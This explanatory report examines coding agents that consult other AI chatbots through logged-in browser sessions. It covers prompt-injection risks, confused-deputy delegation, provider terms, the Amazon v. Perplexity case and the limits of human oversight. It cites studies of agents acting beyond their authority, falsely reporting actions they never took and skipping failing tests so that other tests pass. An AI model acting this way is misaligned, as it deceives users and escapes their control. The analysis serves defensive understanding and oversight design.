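*ATrust* describes a more flexible version that admits outside information only if it is relevant to the user's task. This rule could let through a useful instruction such as "test a repeated order" while excluding a request to upload the settings file. But a clever attacker can make a harmful step look relevant.

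Software can also check each action before it happens and block it if it doesn't serve the user's task. When Lee and colleagues tested such a check, it reduced the average rate of unreported harmful actions from 29.1% to 8.9%, though the rate was still 17.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A person could approve each action instead, but people also miss things and get tired of being asked.

A limit is more dependable if it doesn't rely on the model's judgment. According to Dabirsiaghi, OpenAI's Codex blocks network access in its default mode for editing a project, so a planted command to download a program fails there. pi has no built-in sandbox and runs commands without asking for permission. The developer could have her agent try the chatbot's suggestions in a copy of the project that has no network access and no live payment key. This takes some setup, and tests that need the card processor won't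 run. The agent could still add a hidden weakness to the payment code, and the sandbox wouldn't protect her if she copied that change into the real shop.

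## Delegation: whose authority the agent uses and who answers for the result

When the developer sends her coding agent to a chatbot, she delegates a task and some authority to carry it out, but she keeps the responsibility. If the shop charges a customer twice, the customer will complain to her, not to the agent. An employee who gets a job usually also gets the access it requires and has to answer for misusing it. When an AI agent uses another AI through its web page, the task, authority and responsibility no longer all belong to the same party.

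### Task, authority and responsibility

The task gets narrower at each step. The developer wants payment code that is safe to release. The coding agent has to get a second review and fix any problems it finds, and the chatbot only has to answer a question about one file. The chatbot doesn't need all the context, but the agent may leave out something that matters. If the developer said refunds must keep working as they do now and the agent omits this from its prompt, the chatbot may suggest a fix that changes how refunds work.

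The agent usually has more authority than the review requires. It needs to send messages and read the replies, but the logged-in session usually also lets it read old conversations, delete them and change the account's settings. The cookie that keeps the user signed in doesn't record why the agent opened the page.

The chatbot receives every message as if the account holder had typed it, so it can't distinguish a question the developer asked for from one the agent made up. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction that the coding agent picks up and repeats in a prompt. The attacker's text would then reach the chatbot with the developer's authority.

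Two sets of OpenAI terms make the developer responsible. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover personal ChatGPT accounts, make the account holder responsible for everything that happens under the account. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, say that users of the company's own agents decide what access and authority to give them, are responsible for what the agents do and share, and must provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. If the developer used an OpenAI agent to consult another company's chatbot and the agent passed on a customer's complaint, these terms would make her responsible for that disclosure.

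She can't recover much if the chatbot's review is wrong. OpenAI tells users to check answers before relying on them and, as far as the law allows, caps its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the past year. On a $200-a-month plan, that is at most $2,400, and a faulty checkout could easily cost a busy shop more.

### Does the user's permission cover the agent?

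Even when a user may use an account, an agent acting for her may use it only if the provider lets customers use their accounts through an agent. This is because some permissions are personal. For example, a gym member can send a friend to collect a bag from her locker, but she usually can't send the friend to exercise in her place.

One reply is that the agent is a tool, like a browser that fills in an address at checkout, and not another person, so the developer herself is using the account. This argument is most convincing for a single review that she would otherwise have pasted in by hand. It is less convincing when an agent asks questions all night, since the provider may have set the subscription price on the assumption that customers use the service for only part of the day.

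Even with the provider's consent, the agent may use the developer's account only to get the review, because that is the task she gave permission for. She didn't agree to let it read her letter to her divorce lawyer, for example. But there is no way to set that limit with an ordinary login.

Personal accounts raise a further problem if the developer works for the shop rather than owning it. Even if she is allowed to use her own chatbot account and her manager has asked for a review, she may not have permission to send the shop's code through that account. OpenAI's terms require users to have all the rights and permissions needed for the material they submit, and anyone who uses the service for an organisation must have authority to accept the terms on its behalf. An agent that finds a chatbot open and logged in can't tell from that whether the employer has agreed.

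### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" (the model's answers), but they don't ban automation in general. Read literally, the extraction ban covers a script that presses the copy button and returns the review to the coding agent, and probably also an agent that reads the review on the screen and saves it. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* include the same ban.

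A narrower reading is that OpenAI wants to stop people from harvesting answers in bulk. After all, OpenAI sells agents that read web pages for their users. *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, OpenAI's guide to its coding agent, lists signed-in browser sessions among the things Codex can use, but it doesn't give permission to extract answers from ChatGPT. A business account doesn't help much, since OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers from extracting data by any method the APIs don't permit.

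The consumer terms also forbid users from circumventing rate limits. *Prompt & Skill Toolkit*, a set of workshop materials, recommends sending large questions about code to ChatGPT Pro through Oracle when they would use up Codex's allowance. OpenAI counts usage of the two products separately, so a subscriber who does this is arguably just using what she paid for. Spreading questions over several accounts to escape the weekly cap on GPT-6 Pro would be much harder to defend.

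Anthropic's consumer terms are stricter. They forbid access through "automated or non-human means", including bots and scripts, unless the customer uses an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. Another company's coding agent that opens Claude's chat page under a personal login would therefore need Anthropic's permission. The copy of the terms that ConductAtlas captured on 21 October 2026 (*Anthropic consumer terms*) was still dated 8 October 2025, so the rule is older than ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser.

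The developer of the NotebookLM server recommends using a separate Google account, which limits what the user loses if Google suspends it but doesn't give her Google's consent.

### Training on another model's answers

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, users get whatever rights OpenAI has in the answers but may not use the answers to develop models that compete with OpenAI. The developer therefore owns the review of her payment module but has agreed not to use it to develop a competing model. The business terms make two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune models that OpenAI provides, and they may build models that mainly sort or label data if they don't distribute or sell those models. A shop with a business account could use ChatGPT's answers to train an internal model that sorts bug reports, but not to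 train a coding assistant to sell as a competitor to Codex.

Using a review to fix code isn't distillation, because it doesn't change any model. But distillation could follow without anyone planning it if the coding agent runs on another company's model and the developer lets that company train on her sessions. ChatGPT's review in those sessions may then end up in a competitor's training data. OpenAI's terms don't specify who would have "used" the output in that case.

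Providers reasonably object to deliberate distillation, because they spend heavily to build a model and a competitor could get some of the benefit for the price of subscriptions. But they trained their own models largely on text that other people wrote. OpenAI also sells so many products that a ban on competing models restricts many developers.

Providers struggle to enforce such a ban without affecting honest users, because they can see the questions but not what happens to the answers. A thousand coding questions from a busy shop's agent may look much like a thousand questions from somebody collecting training data. A ban on all automated use is easier to enforce, but it also blocks the shop's agent.

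### How providers have enforced their rules

In February 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude subscriptions in other companies' agents, such as OpenClaw. Those agents had used login tokens, which let a program use an account without its password. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026), the change forced users to pay full API prices, about ten times as much, while OpenAI still allowed such use of its subscriptions.

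The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* mentions reports of disabled accounts and quotes Anthropic as calling the change a clarification and promising not to cancel accounts. These are minor outlets, and they don't establish how many people lost access. The tokens worked through code, not the chat page, but an agent that types into the page takes advantage of the same price difference, so Anthropic would have the same financial reason to object.

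AI Hackers' *Anthropic TOS changes 2025*, another weak source, reports that Anthropic has also cut companies' access to Claude. In June 2025, the coding tool Windsurf lost nearly all of its direct access with less than a week's notice. That August, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access over benchmarking and safety tests that Anthropic considered a breach of its rules on competition. API customers have the provider's consent, but the provider can withdraw it.

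None of these cases involved an individual whose agent asked a chatbot for a code review, so they are poor evidence of how likely such a user is to lose her account. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or close accounts that breach its terms. It also states that a delay in enforcing a rule doesn't waive the rule, so months of use without trouble don't amount to permission.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

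The best-known court case on agents that use a customer's login concerns shopping, not chatbots. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's launch, and again afterwards, that Perplexity's AI products could not access its store. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

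On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). Chesney relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that had continued to send messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Power Ventures' users had agreed to the messages, but their agreement wasn't enough once Facebook had objected. The appeals court put Chesney's order on hold while it considered the case.

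On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned for the three judges that the hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or company. The Assistant is a tool, so the court had to decide whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

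They also worried that, because the law carries criminal penalties, Amazon's interpretation might have made people who used Comet to shop guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation.

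The ruling gives the developer only limited protection. The judges confined it to the facts of the case, left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling makes it less likely that consulting a chatbot through an agent counts as hacking, but the chatbot's terms may still forbid it. If the user is the one who accesses the site, she is also the obvious person to hold to those terms.

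It may also matter where the browser runs. An extension in the developer's own Chrome resembles Comet, but ChatGPT Work's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers, which contact the website directly. The court expressly didn't decide whether a company's control of an agent could mean that the company itself enters the site, so a provider that objected to cloud browsers could try that argument.

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex (2026)). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. According to *Amazon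 blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin (2026)), both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, the approach the August ruling had left open.

### What users and providers can fairly ask for

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complains that Meta's agent, Muse, doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which may be bad for some customers but is also bad for Amazon's sales. Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

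The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The judges also thought that an order against Perplexity would reduce consumer choice.

A chatbot provider has a better argument about cost than Amazon does, because it pays for the computing power behind every answer, whereas a shop benefits when an agent's visit ends in an order. But the provider can limit that cost with a cap on use, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Pro, and a cap works whether a person or a program types the question. The provider therefore seems to have less reason to refuse the developer one review a day, within her allowance, just because software pasted in the file.

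Providers have good reason to want agents to identify themselves, because otherwise they can't set separate limits for agents or investigate one that misbehaves. The dispute over Comet began because Perplexity chose not to have the browser signal that the user had activated an agent. Sending the signal was a problem for Perplexity because Amazon could have used it to block the Assistant altogether. Users have little reason to disclose that they are using an agent if providers respond only by banning it.

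### One user's experiment with Codex and ChatGPT Pro

On 28 July 2026, a user published an experiment in which Codex gave work to ChatGPT Pro. Codex split a difficult job into separate conversations in three browser tabs. After nearly 20 rounds of messages, it brought the result back to the project on the user's computer for testing and documentation. Tenten's *Codex–ChatGPT Pro dual-agent workflow* describes the run and translates the user's prompt. The example illustrates how to organise such work, but a single run with no comparison to Codex working alone can't establish that the method produces better code.

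In the payment example, the consulted AI reviews code that the driving agent wrote. Here the consulted AI, ChatGPT Pro, did the research and wrote code as an "external senior engineer", while the driving agent, Codex, prepared the assignment, chose the files and decided whether the result was acceptable. Tenten considers it essential that the engineer can't approve its own work.

The prompt has 14 rules. They require Codex to leave out passwords and keys, scan the files for secrets before uploading them, and write an assignment with explicit acceptance criteria. After ChatGPT Pro returns its work, Codex must apply the changes in a separate copy of the project and run the tests there. If something fails, Codex must send back the error and its location and ask for the smallest complete repair. The tests are especially important because both products run on OpenAI's models, which may make the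 same mistakes.

The prompt then allows Codex to read the project, use the browser, talk to ChatGPT Pro, change local files and run tests. Without the user's explicit authorisation, Codex may not commit or publish changes, deploy the software, alter a live database or work with real users' data. The user also wrote an optional sentence that lets Codex publish the code to the project's main branch once every test has passed, but not deploy it. In that version, the permission to publish comes from the user, and passing the tests is a condition for using it.

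Codex must also stop when the site asks for a password, a two-factor code or proof that the user is human, and it may never ask the user to reveal a password or code. It must stop for account selection too, which is a sensible precaution because an agent that chooses between a personal and a work account also chooses whose permission it relies on and which company's data rules apply.

Most of these limits are weak because they are only sentences in a prompt. If the user's computer holds a credential for publishing code, Codex could still use it despite being told not to. The user also told Codex to settle technical questions with ChatGPT Pro by itself, so a bad suggestion could affect many rounds before a person reads it. The prompt also covers only what the user allows. OpenAI may be less likely to object because it makes both products, but its ban on automatic extraction has no exception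 for Codex. As Tenten points out, Codex directing ChatGPT Pro isn't an official feature.

### Authority that can shrink but not grow

Near the end, the prompt instructs Codex not to widen its permissions just because ChatGPT Pro recommends an operation. This applies the general rule that nobody can pass on more authority than they have.

The agent should be allowed to do only those things that the task requires and that the developer is also allowed to do. If the agent delegates part of the work, the next system should get no permissions that the agent lacks. For the payment review, the developer might be allowed to edit code, run tests, ask the chatbot, read old chats and deploy to the live shop, but the task requires only editing, testing and asking. If the chatbot replies "This is fixed, deploy it now", the agent still may not deploy unless the developer adds that permission, because the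 chatbot has no authority to grant it.

Security researchers call a program a *confused deputy* if a party with less authority tricks it into misusing its own authority. A coding agent that deploys code on a chatbot's advice would fit this description.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, turn the rule into a procedure that software can apply whenever one agent calls another. Different limits combine in different ways:

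| Type of limit | How it combines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Keep only those that both agents may use | {search, edit, send} and {search, send, delete} give {search, send} |
| Budget | The helper can't exceed what the caller has left | With $5 left, a helper with a $20 limit gets at most $5 |
| Security level | The stricter one applies | A confidential job stays confidential |
| Human approval | The helper inherits the requirement | If the caller needs approval to send, so does the helper |

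The procedure aims to add only the restrictions that the rules require. It also assesses both the agent's actions and the result. For example, if the coding agent fixed the double charge correctly but deployed the fix without permission, the job would count as a failure. When the budget is running out and the agent has saved nothing, the software directs it to produce a draft or a partial result. This would be useful in a long exchange with a chatbot, which might otherwise end after 20 rounds of messages with nothing in the project folder.

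In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, the software intervened in 94.8% of rule violations, so about one in 20 went ahead without intervention. The software eliminated cases where a helper ran under looser security than its caller, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. The researchers measured compliance with their own rules instead of using a public test of attacks, so the figures don't show how well the method would withstand a determined attacker.

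The procedure also needs software that can check every step, which a company can install for its own agents but not for somebody else's chatbot. When the coding agent opens the chatbot's page, the site receives a login that covers everything the developer may do there, rather than the short list *A*.

An agent's authority can even grow when it delegates. Suppose the developer forbids her agent to use any website except the chatbot's, because she worries that other sites may contain planted instructions. If the chatbot can search the web, the agent can ask it to look something up and read the result. The agent then regains much of the access she took away, without breaking her rule. To prevent this, she has to turn off the chatbot's search as well.

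She can also limit the agent's authority by letting it reach the chatbot only through a script like pi-oracle's. The agent then can't delete old conversations or change the settings, even if the login would allow it.

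## Oversight: what users, employers and providers can see and stop

*Oversight* means being able to see what an agent is doing, understand it, and intervene while that still makes a difference. A log alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the coding agent saves every message it exchanges with the chatbot, and the developer opens the file on Friday. She learns that on Monday the agent removed the fraud check on small orders because the chatbot suggested it. The log will help her repair the damage, but four days of orders have already gone through without the check. Watching live isn't enough either if she doesn't understand the code under discussion, because she won't know when to stop the agent.

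In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found at least four ways that developers oversee the software agents they use: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. A developer whose agent consults a chatbot can still do all four with the agent, but has much less control over the chatbot.

### Four views of the same review

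Nobody sees the whole consultation. The table compares what four parties can see of the payment review.

| View | Visible | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's screen | The chatbot's page, with the prompt, the answer and usually the model's name | Anything that happens while she looks elsewhere, and the agent's reasons for its questions |
| The driving agent's trace | What the agent read, typed and clicked, and its later edits to the code | How the chatbot reached its answer, and anything on the page that the agent didn't capture |
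| The chatbot's company | The messages, files and answers, the account, and its own model's work | The purpose of the whole task, and what the agent did with the answer |
| An employer's security team | With a centrally managed agent, its prompts, answers and tool calls | The rest of a personal chatbot account, and agents that the employer doesn't manage |

The agent's trace can be incomplete because it depends on what the agent took in. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI keeps no separate, complete record of what Codex does in Chrome. It stores browser activity only if that activity becomes part of Codex's context, for example as page text, a screenshot or a tool call. When a script operates the page, the stored activity may be only the text of the other AI system's answer.

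The trace also lacks the chatbot's full reasoning, which its provider usually keeps hidden, though the chatbot may display a summary. The reasoning may stay hidden even when the developer uses an API. Pydantic, which makes a library for building agents, describes the reasoning that OpenAI's models pass between requests as encrypted. The developer can therefore read the model's conclusion that line 212 charges the card twice, but not which other explanations the model considered and rejected.

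Even a complete trace can be hard to use, because the important choice may be one line among thousands. For instance, the agent might assume that refunds are outside the scope of the review and never tell the developer. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find consequential choices the agent didn't bring to the user's attention and locate the evidence.

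The chatbot's company is best placed to see the answer, but it can see little of why it was requested or how it will be used. A request for ways to charge a card twice without triggering an error could come from a fraudster or from a shop testing its own checkout. The company can refuse the request or suspend the account, but it can't undo an edit to the shop's code.

If the developer worked for a larger company, its security team might see more. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta feature that lets customers on the Enterprise plan retrieve a transcript of each session, including prompts, responses and tool calls, along with the employee's verified identity and timestamps. The beta excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions run through other companies' clouds, such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for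 enterprise* adds that a company can feed Cowork's activity events into its security monitoring and match them to these transcripts.

The team usually learns from a transcript about the payment module only after it has left the company. To stop it from leaving, administrators can list the websites that Claude may or may not use, and Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive list. But a list of websites can't by itself distinguish the employer's ChatGPT account from the developer's own. If the developer runs an open-source agent on a personal laptop, the team may see none of its activity.

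### What the user approves when she clicks "Allow"

By default, Codex asks for permission before it uses a new website. The user can allow the site for the current chat, allow it permanently or refuse. Once the developer has allowed ChatGPT's site, this setting does not limit how many questions the agent can send. To upload files from her computer, the agent needs a separate permission in Chrome, which she turns on once for all files. A broader setting, which OpenAI marks "Elevated Risk", lets Codex use any website without asking.

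OpenAI requires Codex to ask the user each time before it uses their browsing history, and the user can't choose to always allow it. The documentation describes no similar check on the messages that Codex types into a site.

The Codex app became part of the ChatGPT desktop app in 2026. ChatGPT's built-in browser asks for permission to use a new website unless the user has already allowed the site or chosen a more permissive setting. OpenAI tells users to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong account. In the app's settings, users can review the sites they have allowed in Chrome and remove apps from the always-allowed list (OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*).

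Claude's extension for Chrome has three modes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes:

| Mode | What happens before Claude acts |
|---|---|
| Manually approve | In the Cowork side panel, Claude asks about each action. The user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. |
| Automatically approve | Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and sometimes asks the user. |
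| Skip all approvals | Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically. |

Automatic approval is the default in the Cowork side panel. In the older side panel, manual approval means that the user approves a plan naming the websites and the general approach. Claude then works within that plan by itself, except for certain sensitive actions. The developer might therefore approve "ask ChatGPT to review the payment module" without seeing any messages.

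The guide also requires Claude to get explicit permission, in every mode, before entering potentially sensitive information into a website. That might stop it from sending the live payment key. It is less clear whether the shop's source code counts as sensitive, or how this rule fits with a mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask. Another rule prohibits Claude from carrying out instructions found in web content. Taken literally, this would stop Claude from following a chatbot's advice to change line 212, though Anthropic probably meant the rule for planted instructions.

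Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* makes the user responsible for any messages Claude sends, including those it sends without asking. But a user can approve every click without reviewing the messages. When Claude asks to press "send", the developer can see that a message is about to go out, but to judge its contents she has to read the prompt and open the attachment, which in this example is about 200,000 characters long. People also tend to check requests less carefully after many earlier ones were fine.

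A more useful approval would show the user the content and where it is going. *consult-chatgpt-pro-browser*, an add-on for coding agents, makes the user confirm both and requires the removal of credentials. A security audit, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *consult-chatgpt-pro-browser* (2026), still rated the add-on a medium risk, partly because it sends local data to an outside service. Another tool, described in repo-harness' *ChatGPT browser engine*, offers a dry run that checks the prompt, the choice of files and their size without opening ChatGPT. The developer can read the prompt during the dry run, before the agent is waiting for her. The tool also rejects password files and private keys by default.

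### What goes wrong when people delegate to agents

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of users' complaints about delegation. The researchers collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight communities that discuss AI agents and coding tools. They developed a list of failure types by reading posts and having an AI model look for types they had missed. They counted only failures in how the agent carried out the task, such as acting without permission, and excluded cases where it simply couldn't solve a coding problem.

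A model then classified all the posts. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action the agent never took |
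| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Making a drastic change without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skipping failing tests so that the rest pass |

These are shares of the failures that people chose to post about, so they don't show how often agents fail. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures in a hand-labelled sample. Only 42 failures involved an agent delegating to subagents beyond what the user had authorised, and the study had no category for an agent consulting another company's chatbot.

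In July and August 2026, the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61 across categories). Bypassing a security control had one of the highest severity ratings, at 4.24 out of 5.

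These are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether the participants would have noticed the failures. Still, they suggest a problem with relying on users' experience. Only 1 of the 14 people who rated information exposure reported experiencing it, compared with 11 of 17 for agents that kept running without making progress. Exposure may be rarer, but users can also only report what they notice, and a wasted hour is much easier to notice than a customer's name in a prompt to a chatbot.

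The study also shows how much work supervision takes. One Reddit user complained that watching the agent made the job take several times longer than doing it alone. A survey participant compared the code before and after the agent's changes, then discarded all the changes and redid the fix by hand. That person now reads every change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary, but rated the failure only slightly serious.

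Participants' most common proposal for the long run was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the proposed measures. This takes little effort, but in 13% of the failures on Reddit, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. People more often suggested restricting permissions for agents that exceeded their authority, and they suggested checking the work by hand for agents that misreported it.

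### What companies disclose about their agents

Before relying on an agent, the developer might want to know how its maker tested it. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of 240 entries about safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23.

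Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are documents that describe a system and its safety tests. The other agents relied at most on tests of the underlying model, which may not cover what happens once the model has a browser and a logged-in session. An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public, so a company may have run tests it didn't publish. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

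Ten of the agents in the index provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six only summarized it. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that act autonomously had none. Users of five agents couldn't easily intervene until the task was finished.

Websites often can't tell that an agent is visiting. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI. Seven published stable technical identifiers and network addresses that a website could use to recognise them. Six identified themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

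The index predates ChatGPT Work and the October 2026 update to ChatGPT's Chrome extension, so it doesn't cover how those products identify themselves. Even with a signature, the chatbot's company would know only which product sent the message, not why, so it couldn't distinguish the shop's test from the fraudster's.

### Is a web page easier to supervise than an API?

One argument for using the web page is that the developer can watch the conversation. It is in plain language, the page usually names the model, and she can interrupt and type a correction. Someone who can't program could do the same. An API call passes between two programs, so the user may see only the result unless a programmer has built a way to display the call. This is a good argument for a single review with a few messages.

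User oversight gets weaker as the agent speeds up. A person reading 250 words a minute needs about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token review (about 3,750 words), but the agent can start editing the code within seconds. The Codex experiment involved nearly 20 rounds of messages across three tabs. All of the messages were on web pages, but the user didn't have to read them, because in the prompt that Tenten translates, the user agreed to step in only for logins, verification and major product decisions.

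Slow answers don't help much either, because people find something else to do while they wait. One of 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while Codex worked. Claude in Chrome supports this way of working because it continues when the user switches tabs, sends a notification when it needs something, and can run tasks on a schedule (Anthropic).

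The browser may also be hidden. ask-pro, a tool that lets coding agents question ChatGPT Pro, starts its browser minimised on Windows once the user has logged in, and shows the window again if the user needs to act. Oracle has options to hide the window, run Chrome without one, or use a browser on another computer. Hiding the browser spares the user the interruptions that pi-oracle's developer ran into, but it also keeps the user from watching the page, which was supposed to make working through the page safer.

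Even people who look at the page can miss what is on it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that shows its browser live beside a written trace. Together, the person and agent got 10 of 12 attempts wrong when comparing the prices of aquarium passes, and one of nine wrong when ordering a pizza. In the pizza failure, the trace listed three items as added to the cart and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

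The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar problem with code. In their main experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a defect that the available checks didn't catch. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining confident, sometimes because they ran only generic checks and sometimes because they misread the evidence. A double charge that no test covers would be a silent defect, and users wouldn't see it by reading a conversation in which the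 chatbot approves the code.

A program that uses an API can also save each prompt and answer as readable text. The web page is therefore easier to supervise mainly when one person follows one conversation and has no other way to display it. When conversations run in several tabs or a hidden window, the developer depends on a record, as she would with an API.

### A record of one consultation

The record should let the developer, or somebody who wasn't there, reconstruct the review and check it. Six items are enough for the payment module:

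| Item | What to save | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Every message the agent sent, word for word | A leading question, or a customer's name |
| Files | The name and exact version of each file | A file the agent shouldn't have sent, or a review of outdated code |
| Model shown | The name on the page before the prompt and after the answer | A switch to a weaker model |
| Full answer | The complete text, including warnings and citations | Advice that the agent ignored or misreported |
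| Conversation link | The web address and the account | A difference between the saved answer and the original |
| Actions that followed | Code changes, commands, test results, and whether anything went live | A change that neither the task nor the answer called for |

Existing tools already save much of this. For each consultation, repo-harness keeps the prompt, the full conversation, the final answer, a log of events, and details such as times and the provider. Its list of saved files doesn't include a record of what the coding agent did next. The prompt in the Codex experiment requires a final report covering those actions, the conversation links, the test results and any unverified risks. It also requires a digest of the uploaded archive, which is a short code calculated from the archive's contents that would change if anyone altered them.

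However, Codex writes that report itself, and false accounts of what an agent did made up 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found. The developer should therefore take the last item from her version control system and the command log, and use the agent's report only as a guide to them.

If an account can't use Gemini's Pro model, Oracle switches to another one and records the switch only when the user has turned on detailed logging, so the user may not know which model answered. An incomplete answer can look finished, so ask-pro marks some answers as incomplete and includes instructions for agents to resume the session or ask again.

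Keeping the conversation link can conflict with privacy. A temporary chat limits how long OpenAI keeps the module, but ask-pro recommends normal chats for code reviews because they are easier to recover. The developer could use a normal chat, check the saved answer against it, and then delete the chat. Her saved copy would still contain the module and perhaps the customer's complaint, so ask-pro advises users to exclude its folder from version control. Otherwise, the agent could publish that copy with the code.

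## Which risks a programmatic connection would remove

The developer's coding agent could instead send the payment module to the same chatbot, with the same question, through an API, a connection that the chatbot's company built for software. This would remove only the risks that came from the web page or from her personal login. The risks that come from asking another AI system for help would remain. For example, the chatbot could still wrongly report that line 212 charges the card twice.

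### The alternatives to the web page

The table compares the web page with four alternatives. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard that the NotebookLM server uses to offer its tools to agents. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, is a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that lets a web page list actions for agents to call directly.

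| Connection | What the agent sends | How the service identifies the caller | How access is limited or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Clicks, typed text and uploads | A person's logged-in session | The user logs out, or the company suspends the account |
| API | A request in a documented format, with the model's name, the prompt and any files | A key or token | The user or the company cancels the key or caps its use |
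| MCP | The name of a tool and its inputs | Usually a key or token, if the server is remote | The server offers fewer tools, or the user revokes the token |
| Agent2Agent | A message or task for another agent | The login method that the other agent's public description requires | The company that runs the other agent refuses the login |
| WebMCP | The name of an action on the page and its inputs | The user's existing session | The site removes the action, or the user turns the feature off |

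For the payment review, an API key is better than a cookie because it normally lets software send requests to a model without giving it access to the user's conversations on the chat page. The developer can also cancel the key without logging herself out of the chatbot.

MCP standardises the messages but not the tools. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two code-hosting sites. A server for GitHub may require a project's owner and name, while one for GitLab may require a project identifier.

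An agent that uses MCP may still depend on a web page, as it does with the NotebookLM server and Safari's new MCP server. According to WebKit's *Introducing the Safari MCP server for web developers*, any compatible agent can use Safari's server to read pages, take screenshots, click, type and run JavaScript. The server runs on the user's computer and has no access to AutoFill data. In *A cleaner way to let AI use my browser*, Hoeijmakers (2026) found it more stable in the Safari 27 beta than the Chrome extensions for ChatGPT and Claude, but ran no controlled comparison. A coding agent that consulted a chatbot through Safari's server would still have to find the text box and work out when the answer was complete.

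With Agent2Agent, each agent has a public description of what it can do and how callers must log in. An agent that receives a task can report that it is still working, ask for more information or return a result. This would suit a slow code review, but the developer could use it only if the chatbot's company ran such an agent for outside callers.

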